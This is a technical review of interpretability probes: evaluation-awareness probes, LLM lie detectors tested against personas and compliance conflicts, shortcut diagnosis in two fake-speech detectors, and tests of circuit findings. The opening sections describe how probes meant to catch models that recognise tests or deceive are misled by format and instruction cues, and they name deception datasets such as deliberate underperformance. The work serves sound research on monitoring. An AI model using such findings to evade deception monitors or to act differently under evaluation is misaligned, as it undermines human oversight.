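Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained 480 probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one for each of six contrasts at each of its 80 layers. They chose one of these probes. The two examples in each of its training pairs asked the same question, such as whether the model was aware of being evaluated, and differed only in whether the answer was the "yes" or the "no" option.

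On 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment, this probe had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. Nguyen and colleagues took this as evidence that the probe had learned more than spurious correlations. They then applied it to four sets of prompts used in deception research. The probe flagged as test-like 100% of the prompts about insider trading, 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, 81% of the role-play prompts and 37% of a set called AI Liar. They concluded that models may recognise many safety tests as artificial.

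The 400 prompts are a weak basis for that conclusion. They served both to choose each probe's layer and the threshold and to measure the AUC. The two sets of prompts also differ in format, since the testing prompts are multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, separated them with an AUC of 0.993 using a classifier that saw only word counts. Unlike the probe, this classifier was trained on the labels, so the two scores are not directly comparable. But any direction that correlates with format will do well on these prompts, and baselines that use length and special characters would not reveal this. Nguyen and colleagues themselves noticed that the probe reacted to real users' maths questions as if they came from a test.

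Noël also tested published probes built in a similar way, from 204 questions with the answers swapped. The test randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference, which removes any consistent information about tests. The resulting directions still scored 70% to 116% as high as the published ones, where the score is the distance of the AUC from 0.5 at the best layer. These models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the 70-billion-parameter model.

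The direction a probe finds also depends on how the prompts describe the test and ordinary use. Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to announce ordinary use, then put the same tasks inside all 36 combinations. Changing the tasks but keeping the wording gave almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 is identical), but the similarity between directions from different wordings averaged only 0.37. Across four sizes of one model, the correlation between the probe's score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording, so a researcher who tried only one wording could have reported either that larger models are more aware of tests or that they are less aware.

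### Separating format from context

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, March 2026) tested the influence of format directly. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and prompts in all four combinations of context (test or real use) and format (benchmark or casual). The standard probe was trained only on test prompts in benchmark format and real-use prompts in casual format, while the repaired probe was trained on all four combinations. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation.

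| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Repaired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | Three standard benchmarks | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test, casual | First lines of MuTual dialogues | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Real use, casual | ShareGPT conversations | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Real use, benchmark format | ShareGPT requests rewritten by a language model | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe labelled nearly all the rewritten requests as evaluation. Length cannot explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training groups. Formality cannot explain it either, because the probe almost never flagged requests rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout. Some of the rewrites had accidentally included answers, but removing these raised the false positive rate from 55–70% to about 94%.

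The repaired probe shows that the activations contain some information besides format that separates these test prompts from these real ones, but it is much weaker evidence that the model is aware of tests. Devbunova evaluated it on a random 20% of prompts from the same sources as its training data, the kind of split that hid the dataset shortcut in Fomin's probes for malicious prompts. MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue, is also an odd choice to represent casual tests. The opening line of a conversation gives a model little reason to suspect a test, so a detection rate of 100% suggests that the probe is detecting MuTual's style. On two other benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, which were not used to train it, the repaired probe labelled all 920 prompts as real use.

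The labels are also a problem because they record where a prompt came from, not whether the model represents it as a test. Most people would take a user's request rewritten with four lettered options for an exam question. If the model also represents it as one, the standard probe is wrong about the prompt's origin but right about the model when it classifies the prompt as a test. Format would then be a shortcut for a probe meant to identify real tests, but ordinary evidence for one meant to detect what the model represents as a test.

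*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It gave 32 models the four-way prompts and asked them to judge the context. The best model's AUC was only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, down from 0.644 on ordinary transcripts, because it tended to call anything in benchmark format an evaluation. The models' own answers therefore depended on format, much as the standard probe's output did.

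Nayan and colleagues also argue that models have a representation of testing that does not depend on format. They trained a probe on the original wording of prompts from the 400-prompt set, and its AUC stayed at 0.98 or higher on rewritten versions, even though one model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. But the two halves of that set differ in subject as well as format, and a rewrite that preserves meaning also preserves the subject, so the probe could be relying on subject.

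### A label for each prompt

To evaluate these probes properly, researchers need to know which prompts the model itself recognises as tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to label these prompts by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. The model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, but to only 5.0% on HarmBench. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the rate to below 1% on every dataset.

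The team then used ten probes, fitted to the original model, to predict the sign before it appeared. At the best position, the four probes trained on contrasting prompts had median AUCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four benchmarks, which is about chance. The best of the other six, trained on reasoning in which the original model had mentioned tests, reached 0.661. One contrast probe scored 0.931 on one benchmark, but every prompt in that benchmark began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

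This doesn't prove that the probes fail on ordinary models, because training may have changed the representations they read, and the sign could be a learned reaction to exam-style questions. But evidence from unmodified models is also discouraging. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of short prompts that announced either a real user or an AI evaluator. In all six models tested, it separated benchmark prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But its scores hardly correlated with how strongly the model's output suggested awareness of a test (at most 0.19), and random directions did about as well. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness, so there was little variation to predict.

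### Lie detectors and role-play

Lie detectors have the same problem with labels and correlated cues. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight existing probes on models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the default assistant and once as one of 15 personas, giving 8,916 responses. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant consistently said, because a false answer can mislead a user whether or not the model is playing a role.

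In the first test, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it. A probe could do well by recognising the persona's prompt, since every answer after it was false. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the persona's prompt. Three further tests reversed correlations that are common in training data:

- **Likelihood:** a game that rewards wrong answers makes the false answer the more probable one.
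- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but does not tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt demands square brackets, so for 7 + 6 the true answer "(13)" disobeys it and the false answer "[11]" obeys.

The table gives the AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank lies as more truthful than true answers. One of the eight existing probes appears in two versions.

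| Probe and its training contrast | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth: true or false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie: the same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE: instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
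| Zou RepE: similar instructions, different fitting method | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay: characters who are honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Cooney: reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy: reply that repeats or contradicts the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| MacDiarmid: yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
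| Goldowsky-Dill SD: yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The Cooney probe's AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers followed the persona's prompt, but it was 0.991 when both followed the default assistant's prompt. In each case, one answer followed a prompt that had not produced it, so that mismatch alone does not explain the drop.

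The pattern was clearest in the compliance test, where all but one of the existing probes scored below 0.4. The exception ranked most answers backwards in the first test. The probes' training data helps explain the low scores. The Cooney and Goldowsky-Dill RepE probes learned from examples in which the system prompt told the model to be honest or dishonest, so the prompt determined the label. In the Cundy data, truthful replies repeated information from the prompt and dishonest ones contradicted it, so agreement with the prompt predicted honesty.

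### Breaking the correlation in training

The new probe adds questions on which truth and obedience conflict to the training data of the Marks/Bürger Lie probe. For example, the system prompt says to answer "No" to everything, the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O, and "Yes" is labeled honest. This raised the AUC from 0.885 to 0.976 with the shared persona and from 0.105 to 1.000 on compliance. The new examples also covered an extra subject, chemical symbols, but a version without it did equally well.

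The remedy is similar to Devbunova's, but the evidence for it is better because the personas were not used in training. The perfect compliance score is less impressive, since the added examples trained the probe to make exactly that distinction. On Gemma 3 27B, the new probe's AUC was 0.900 with the shared persona, below the Cundy probe's 0.934, and only 0.693 with a Harry Potter wizard. On Gemma 4 31B, the Cooney probe scored at least 0.99 on all three reversed correlations but 0.171 with the shared persona, so it must have relied on an unidentified cue.

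The wording of the reply is another possible cue. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge detected lies with an AUC of 0.916. They therefore compared replies that all read "I do not know the answer." On Llama-3.3-70B, 78 of these replies were lies and 112 were honest. Their main probes, built from honest and deceptive role-play, did no better on these replies than random directions could.

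Al Zami and colleagues got better results by pairing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, and putting the same denial after each. The denial was a lie after the first kind of question and honest after the second. The resulting direction separated the lies from the honest replies on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. However, a text classifier could still tell the two kinds of question apart 95% of the time. More closely matched questions reduced that to 86%, and the direction built from them met all 11 criteria the team had set in advance.

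### One lie detector or several

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (February 2026) argue that different kinds of deception need different probes. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B by placing the same factual statements after an honest or a dishonest instruction. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. They infer that such probes detect an intention to deceive. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that each pair of instructions differs in its own accidental ways, as Noël found for test awareness.

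Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Across ten datasets, the default probe had a mean AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative had 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but this is an upper bound because the choice relied on the test results. In a fairer test on new scenarios for each kind of deception, the matching probe ranked in the top three for eight of the 16 kinds, compared with about three expected by chance.

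The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, was on a dataset that pressures models to lie. In one example, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions permit omitting information, and the default probe flags its truthful answer about faulty software as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe treats honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe may instead be tracking whether the model follows instructions, which would explain the result equally well. It had the same kind of training as the Goldowsky-Dill RepE probe, which scored 0.170 on the compliance test, and lying is often the obedient response on this dataset. If the default probe is tracking compliance, better training data might let one probe handle some cases that seemed to need several. Running the new probe on this dataset would test that.

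Separate probes may still be necessary because researchers want them to flag different things. Natarajan and colleagues treat an alarm about harmless fiction or role-play as a mistake, whereas von Klinski and colleagues want a probe to flag false statements made in character, and no probe can meet both requirements on the same reply.

### Probing a classifier for its shortcuts

The same problem can undermine a diagnosis of another model. Suppose researchers suspect that a malware detector relies on digital signatures, so they train a probe on its activations to distinguish signed from unsigned files. The unsigned files are also more likely to be packed and to come from different compilers. The probe could reach high accuracy by detecting packing, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the detector represents signatures. Removing the probe's direction from the activations might change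 the detector's verdicts, but this wouldn't show whether signatures, packing or compiler differences were responsible.

It would be better to train the probe on signed and unsigned copies of the same programs, then test it on programs from a new source. Even if the probe passed this test, that would not show whether the detector uses the signature.

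## Two fake-speech detectors with opposite diagnoses

Fake-speech detectors classify a few seconds of audio as either human speech or speech that a computer generated or altered. They are meant to protect people from fraud and voice-based login systems from impostors. In *Watching the Wrong Thing*, Gavin Lee (2026) ran the same nine analyses on two of these detectors, AASIST and SSL-AASIST, and got different results on several. Both are public research models, and Lee did not audit any product that uses them.

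### How the two detectors are built

AASIST is tiny, with about 298,000 parameters. Its front end uses 70 fixed filters to split the sound into frequency bands. The back end has a spectral branch, which compares frequencies, and a temporal branch, which compares moments in the clip. The branches exchange information, and the network then summarises the clip in 160 numbers, called the embedding. A final linear layer, the readout, turns the embedding into one score for "genuine" and one for "fake".

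Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, built SSL-AASIST by replacing the filters with XLS-R, a network of about 300 million parameters already trained on recordings in 128 languages. They trained XLS-R further together with the back end, and used RawBoost to add noise and distortion to the training audio. Their paper also describes replacing one of AASIST's pooling steps with a learned attention layer, so SSL-AASIST's back end may not match AASIST's exactly.

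Both detectors learned from ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of genuine and fake speech. Its training set has 2,580 genuine clips and 22,800 fakes made with six methods, according to Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*

### The silence shortcut

Researchers had known since at least 2021 that this collection contains a shortcut. Genuine clips have longer silences at the beginning and end than fakes, because developers usually trim the audio they use to train speech synthesisers. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) gave a small network only the length of each clip's opening silence, and it reached an equal error rate (EER) of 15.1% on the evaluation set. The EER is a detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine clips it rejects equals the share of fakes it accepts, and guessing gives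 50%. The team also trained a stronger network on untrimmed audio. Its EER rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when they trimmed only the evaluation clips.

AASIST has the same weakness. When Zhang, Li and colleagues cut the silence out of the test clips in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023), AASIST's EER rose from 1.6% to 23.8%. Detectors trained on ordinary clips tended to classify speech without silence as fake. Retraining AASIST on clips without silence reduced the EER only to 21.0%, so the network did not easily learn to use other evidence that worked on new kinds of fakes.

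Some of what the detectors lost may have been legitimate evidence. A real silence contains breathing and background noise that a synthesiser may not reproduce, and a detector can reasonably use that. But the length of the silence is not legitimate evidence, because it depends on how someone prepared the clips. Elabid and Arar found the opposite pattern in In-the-Wild, a collection of celebrity recordings, where the median opening silence was 0.24 seconds for fakes and zero for genuine speech.

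Elabid and Arar also looked for the cue inside WavLM, a speech network similar to XLS-R. They kept its weights fixed and trained a small classifier on each of its 12 layers. Trimming only the test clips raised the EER at every layer, by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points. Linear probes recovered the length of the opening silence about equally well from every layer, so a developer could not avoid the cue by choosing a different layer.

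The closest evidence about SSL-AASIST comes from a detector with the same front end, similar augmentation and a related back end. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) added four seconds of silence to the end of each fake clip. The detector's weighted error score rose to about 45 times its original value, a large multiple partly because that value was only 0.004. A version whose training included trimmed clips, among other changes, went from 0.203 to about 0.28. It depended much less on silence but was the worse detector, even on the altered clips.

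Lee did not test for silence, so the audit shows where the detectors' verdicts and errors arise without identifying the cue responsible.

### An accurate probe that does not move the verdict

One of Lee's experiments compared two ways to find the direction in a network's activations that stands for "fake". The first direction, d, is the average activation for fakes minus the average for genuine clips. At the output of AASIST's spectral branch, adding d to the activations of genuine speech reduced the probability of "genuine" from 0.997 to 0.015. Subtracting d from the activations of fake speech raised that probability from 0.107 to 0.885. A random direction of the same length barely changed either probability.

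The second way was to train a probe by logistic regression on the same activations. The probe was 98.8% accurate on new clips. Its weights form a direction, w, along which the probe's score rises fastest. To test whether the detector also uses w, Lee pushed genuine clips along d, w and a random direction, each by a distance of 3 in units that the post does not define. The probability of "genuine" was 0.033 after the push along d, 0.997 along w and 0.999 along the random direction, so the probe's direction had essentially no effect on the detector.

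A researcher who checked only the cosine similarity between the two directions would have missed this and concluded that the probe had roughly found the direction the detector uses. The similarity was 0.391, while random directions averaged 0.090 and none of 200 random draws was as high.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had reported a similar pattern in language models. They looked for a direction that distinguishes true statements from false ones, such as claims about which country a city is in. Class averages gave directions that classified about as well as other probes on the whole but had more influence on the models' answers. The reason is that a probe trained for accuracy tends towards

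w ≈ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the class averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each activation varies within each class and which activations vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, reduces the weight of noisy activations and increases the weight of steady ones. This makes the probe more accurate, but the formula does not depend on what the later layers do with the activations.

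An invented example with two activations shows how far apart the directions can be. Suppose the class averages differ by 5 in the first activation and 2 in the second, so d is (5, 2). Within each class, the first has a variance of 25 and the second a variance of 0.2, and they vary independently. Then

w = (5/25, 2/0.2) = (0.2, 10)

The cosine between d and w is 0.39, almost exactly what Lee measured. If the activations are normally distributed, the probe is about 99% accurate, while a classifier that used d would be only about 72% accurate. A push of length 5 along d changes the first activation by 4.6, while the same push along w changes it by 0.1. If the later layers use only that activation, the network makes almost no use of the evidence the probe found.

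The overlap between the two directions also affects how to read Lee's result. Their cosine is 0.391, so moving 3 units along w moves the activation about 1.2 units along d, but the verdict changed only after 2.1 units along d. If only that overlap mattered, changing the verdict would take about 5.4 units along w, and the post gives no results at that distance. Still, w had less effect than the overlap predicts. If the logit difference changes steadily, moving 1.2 units along d should reduce the probability to about 0.93, but it stayed at 0.997.

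The result was weaker elsewhere. The table shows how far Lee had to push before the verdict changed.

| Detector and site | Change | Along d | Along w |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, spectral branch | Genuine to fake | 2.12 | never |
| AASIST, temporal branch | Genuine to fake | 1.05 | 2.66 |
| AASIST, embedding | Genuine to fake | 0.68 | 1.31 |
| SSL-AASIST, temporal branch | Genuine to fake | 1.26 | 2.29 |
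| SSL-AASIST, temporal branch | Fake to genuine | 0.80 | never |
| SSL-AASIST, spectral branch | Not stated | never | never |

Every probe was at least 98.8% accurate. Lee concludes that the probe's direction had no effect in two of six valid tests and was weaker than d in all six. The second claim holds for only five of the tests, because neither direction had any effect in SSL-AASIST's spectral branch. Lee discarded a further test on SSL-AASIST's embedding because random directions also changed the verdict.

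Although d controls the verdict, it does not show what evidence the detector uses. Like the test-awareness probes, d can pick up any difference between the classes. One difference here is the length of the silences, so adding d may partly act as a signal that the silence is missing.

### Finding where a failure occurs

The audit's most practical result is that both detectors rejected most of the genuine speech in ASVspoof 5, a newer collection that neither had trained on. Based on the reported counts, the test had about 1,000 genuine clips and 1,000 fakes. AASIST rejected 702 of the genuine clips and accepted 64 fakes, while SSL-AASIST rejected 576 and accepted no fakes.

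From outside, these look like similar failures. Lee distinguishes three possible causes, each with a different repair:

- **Threshold:** the detector still ranks genuine clips above fakes, but the cut-off is in the wrong place. The repair changes one number.
- **Readout:** the embedding separates the classes, but the final layer weights it badly. The repair refits 161 numbers, one weight for each value in the embedding plus a constant.
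- **Representation:** the embedding no longer separates the classes well. The repair is to retrain the network.

The diagnosis has two parts. First, Lee measured how well a linear probe could separate the classes using the embedding, which is the readout's only input. On familiar data, the probe's AUC was at least 0.999 for both detectors. On ASVspoof 5, it was 0.996 for SSL-AASIST but 0.859 for AASIST. So SSL-AASIST's embedding still contained nearly all the information the readout needed, but AASIST's did not.

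Then Lee tried the two cheap repairs, fitting each on one part of the new data and measuring errors on another.

| Repair | AASIST: error | AASIST: errors removed | SSL-AASIST: error | SSL-AASIST: errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | | 28.7% | |
| Move the threshold | 28.9% | 23% | 4.2% | 85% |
| Refit the readout | 23.0% | 39% | 3.0% | 90% |

SSL-AASIST mostly needed a new threshold. Its scores for both classes had fallen close to zero, but genuine clips still scored higher than fakes, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.0003 separated them again. AASIST's scores for the two classes overlapped, so no threshold could separate them. Refitting AASIST's readout recovered some of the remaining evidence, but the model still misclassified nearly a quarter of the clips.

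The choice of layer matters for this diagnosis. In AASIST, a probe on the spectral branch had an AUC of 0.881 on the new data, compared with 0.859 for a probe on the embedding. Using the earlier layer would have led to an estimate that refitting the readout could remove 48% of the errors instead of 39%. That estimate would be too high because the readout doesn't receive the spectral branch directly, and refitting it can't recover information lost between the branch and the embedding.

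These results are strong evidence that SSL-AASIST's threshold was wrong, because changing a single number on calibration data is unlikely to overfit. The conclusion about AASIST is less certain. A linear probe can miss information that a more complex readout could use, and Lee did not retrain the network to see whether that would fix the remaining errors. The refitted readout also used clips from the same collection as the test, so it could have learned that collection's shortcuts, as detectors for prompt attacks did on random splits.

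The diagnosis does not explain why the scores fell, but missing silence is an obvious possible cause. Rubio and colleagues report that the organisers of ASVspoof 5 trimmed the silence from its evaluation clips and standardised their loudness. If Lee's clips came from that set, detectors that treat missing silence as a sign of fakery would reject genuine speech, as both did. Differences in speakers or recording equipment could have the same effect. Adding silence to the rejected genuine clips would help distinguish these explanations.

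If missing silence caused the low scores, moving the threshold would compensate for the shortcut without removing it. The new threshold could fail on the next collection if silences there are longer again.

Organisations that use such detectors often send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. On familiar data, low confidence had been a good sign that AASIST was wrong. But its average confidence on the genuine clips it wrongly rejected was 0.929, so most of them would never have reached a reviewer.

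### Nine questions, three matching answers

Lee asked the same nine questions about each detector. Three findings held for both, one held only under some conditions, three were reversed, and two questions did not apply to SSL-AASIST. In the table, an attack is a small change to the audio, calculated to change the verdict.

| Question | AASIST | SSL-AASIST | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does low confidence reveal errors? | On familiar data | On familiar data | Transfers |
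| Does evidence of a fake survive inside after a successful attack? | On familiar data | On familiar data | Transfers |
| Does a single direction control the verdict? | Yes | Yes | Transfers |
| Can attacks easily make genuine speech look fake? | Yes | Only on new data | Conditional |
| Which branch carries the verdict? | Both about equally | Mainly temporal | Inverts |
| Which parts of the embedding matter most? | Averages and the shared node | Maxima | Inverts |
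| Why does it fail on new data? | Lost information | Wrong threshold | Inverts |
| Can an attacker avoid the site that drives the verdict? | Testable | Does not arise | Cannot be asked |
| Which frequencies carry the evidence? | No single band | No frequency axis | Cannot be asked |

The last row is the clearest example of a question that applies to one detector but not the other. Each node in AASIST's spectral branch corresponds to a band of frequencies, so Lee could patch one band at a time, and no band had much effect alone. In SSL-AASIST, the corresponding dimensions are abstract outputs of XLS-R that do not represent frequencies.

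The categories involve some judgement. Using both branches to reach a decision is not really the opposite of using one, and AASIST has SSL-AASIST's threshold problem as well as its own. The reversal in the embedding is the most convincing contrast because it can be calculated exactly.

The embedding consists of five blocks of 32 numbers. Two hold the maximum and the average over the temporal branch's nodes, two hold the same for the spectral branch, and the fifth comes from a shared node that collects information from both. The readout is linear, so each block's contribution to the gap between the classes is

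contribution = u · (μ_genuine − μ_fake)

where u is the readout's weights for "genuine" minus its weights for "fake", and both u and the class averages include only that block's 32 numbers. The five contributions add up to the average difference in score between genuine and fake clips.

In AASIST the total was 20.46, with the shared node contributing 5.92 (29%) and the maximum over the temporal branch only 0.36 (2%). In SSL-AASIST the total was similar, at 18.60, but the shared node contributed 1.27 (7%) and the temporal maximum 6.42 (35%). Together, the two maxima accounted for 8% of the gap in AASIST and 62% in SSL-AASIST. Lee reports that each detector's figures varied very little between random seeds compared with the difference between the two detectors.

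The second detector shows that AASIST's design does not always concentrate evidence in the shared node. A researcher who had studied only AASIST could have reported that it does. However, the reversal does not prove that the detectors use different cues. The maxima and averages summarise the same nodes, so both detectors could detect the same cue and summarise it differently.

### What a random control removed

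Comparing the branches shows why patching needs a control. Lee patched each branch's entire activation from a clip of the other class. In SSL-AASIST, patching the temporal branch had an effect of 0.895, 128 times that of patching the spectral branch.

As a control, Lee then patched in random numbers with the same mean and spread as the real activations. This had an effect of 0.645 in the temporal branch, so most of the original effect came from disrupting the branch, regardless of what replaced the activations. Subtracting the control effect left 0.250 for the temporal branch and 0.008 for the spectral branch, which reduced the ratio between them from 128 to 31.

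The temporal branch still mattered more, so the conclusion held. The smaller ratio is also unreliable because its denominator is close to zero. If the spectral effect were 0.004 higher, the ratio would fall to about 21. The difference between the two effects, 0.242, is more informative, especially when compared with AASIST, where the adjusted effects were 0.312 for the spectral branch and 0.306 for the temporal branch. Subtracting the random patch's effect may also understate the temporal effect, because the random patch had already moved the verdict so far that a real patch could add little.

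### How much two detectors can show

One person carried out the audit, which began as a project for an AI safety course. Its main results for AASIST use three random seeds, but several of the interventions on SSL-AASIST use only one. Two detectors are too few to show how often findings transfer in general, and Lee does not treat three in nine as an estimate of that rate.

The comparison cannot establish what caused the differences either, because the detectors differ in their front ends, their training augmentation and possibly part of the back end. Other work suggests that the front end need not be responsible. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) found that three detectors relied on different cues, even though all three use WavLM and perform similarly. The cues included stretches without speech, flaws in particular speech sounds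 and the overall quality of the frequency spectrum. Masking experiments supported those findings.

SSL-AASIST may also have succeeded on the new data partly because XLS-R was trained on similar speech. XLS-R's training data included Multilingual LibriSpeech, a large collection of audiobooks, and the genuine speech in ASVspoof 5 comes from the English part of that collection. The training data may therefore have included some of the same genuine speakers or even the same recordings, though without labels. This could help explain why XLS-R's embedding separated the classes so well when AASIST's did not.

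Lee proposes repeating the comparison on In-the-Wild, which would avoid this overlap. However, the silence cue is reversed there, so a detector that had learned to associate long silences with genuine speech could do badly even if its embedding contained good evidence of synthesis. Running the test with and without trimming the silences would help to separate the effect of the silence cue from the quality of that evidence.

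## How often circuit findings survive stricter tests

In a comparison of just two fake-speech detectors, only three of Lee's nine findings held for both. Other researchers have tested circuit findings more systematically, mostly in language models that do simple tasks such as copying a word. Almost none of these tasks involves a shortcut, but the results still matter here because a claim to have found a shortcut circuit needs the same kinds of evidence as a claim about any other circuit.

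### Strict tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits. Two were synthetic circuits from transformers whose weights had been compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from earlier studies of trained models. In GPT-2 small, for example, one circuit completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Another makes the model predict a later end year for a war that began in 1973.

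The preservation test runs the circuit alone and compares its score with the whole model's on each input. If the two are equivalent, each should score higher about half the time, and the team accepted 40% to 60%. The localisation test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are statistically independent of the original model's. The minimality test removes the circuit's connections one at a time and compares each effect with that of removing a connection from a random path added to the circuit. A connection is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing one from the random path.

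| Circuit | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming variables in Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Names (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |
| Dates (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |

The preservation test is harsh because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. If the model scores 4.00 on every input and the circuit scores 3.99, the circuit fails because it never wins. Passing the localisation test means only that the test detected no dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one.

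The circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. The name and date circuits matched the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But the team could remove about half of the date circuit's connections, and a fifth of the name circuit's, without worsening either circuit's match to the model.

A shortcut circuit found in the same way would therefore probably contain both relevant and irrelevant parts. The localisation failures are more worrying for repairs, because the rest of the network may still contain the shortcut after a developer deletes the circuit.

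### Several circuits that fit equally well

Even when a circuit passes, other circuits in the same network may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to enumerate the possible circuits. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The team found 85 circuits that made no errors when run alone. Each could be described as a combination of logic gates in an average of 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 descriptions.

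They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for units that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's units.

These counts overstate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by only one connection count as separate. But the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so networks trained on harder tasks may have fewer valid circuits. The team could not enumerate the circuits of a full-sized network, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a classifier for handwritten digits.

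*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of how this happens. Two units, A and B, each copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. X might be 1 when a file is unsigned, for instance. Either unit alone reproduces the network's output, and preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them because they are the same size.

Interventions can rule out incomplete accounts of the circuit. If a researcher gives the network a signed file and sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, but an account that includes only B wrongly predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the account that includes only A, so only the account that includes both remains.

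The ambiguity may not matter for diagnosis, since all of these accounts are right that the network reads the signature. Méloux and colleagues note that a pragmatic researcher could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it. The ambiguity does matter for repair, because ablating A would leave the shortcut fully intact in B. Showing that A is sufficient therefore doesn't show that it is the only shortcut circuit.

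### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the same ambiguity in trained language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. If the prompt contained A B C D and later A B C, the model should produce D. The team varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran the circuit search ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five models, which produced 75 circuits.

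The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger, but these differences don't by themselves show that the models had a special mechanism for rare words. Connections found with one frequency band also helped with the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Repeated searches on the same band also gave different circuits, apparently because many sets of connections were interchangeable.

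Failure to find a difference is convincing only if the method could have found one. The team therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, and the analysis detected the difference. In the copying task, it could still miss effects smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model.

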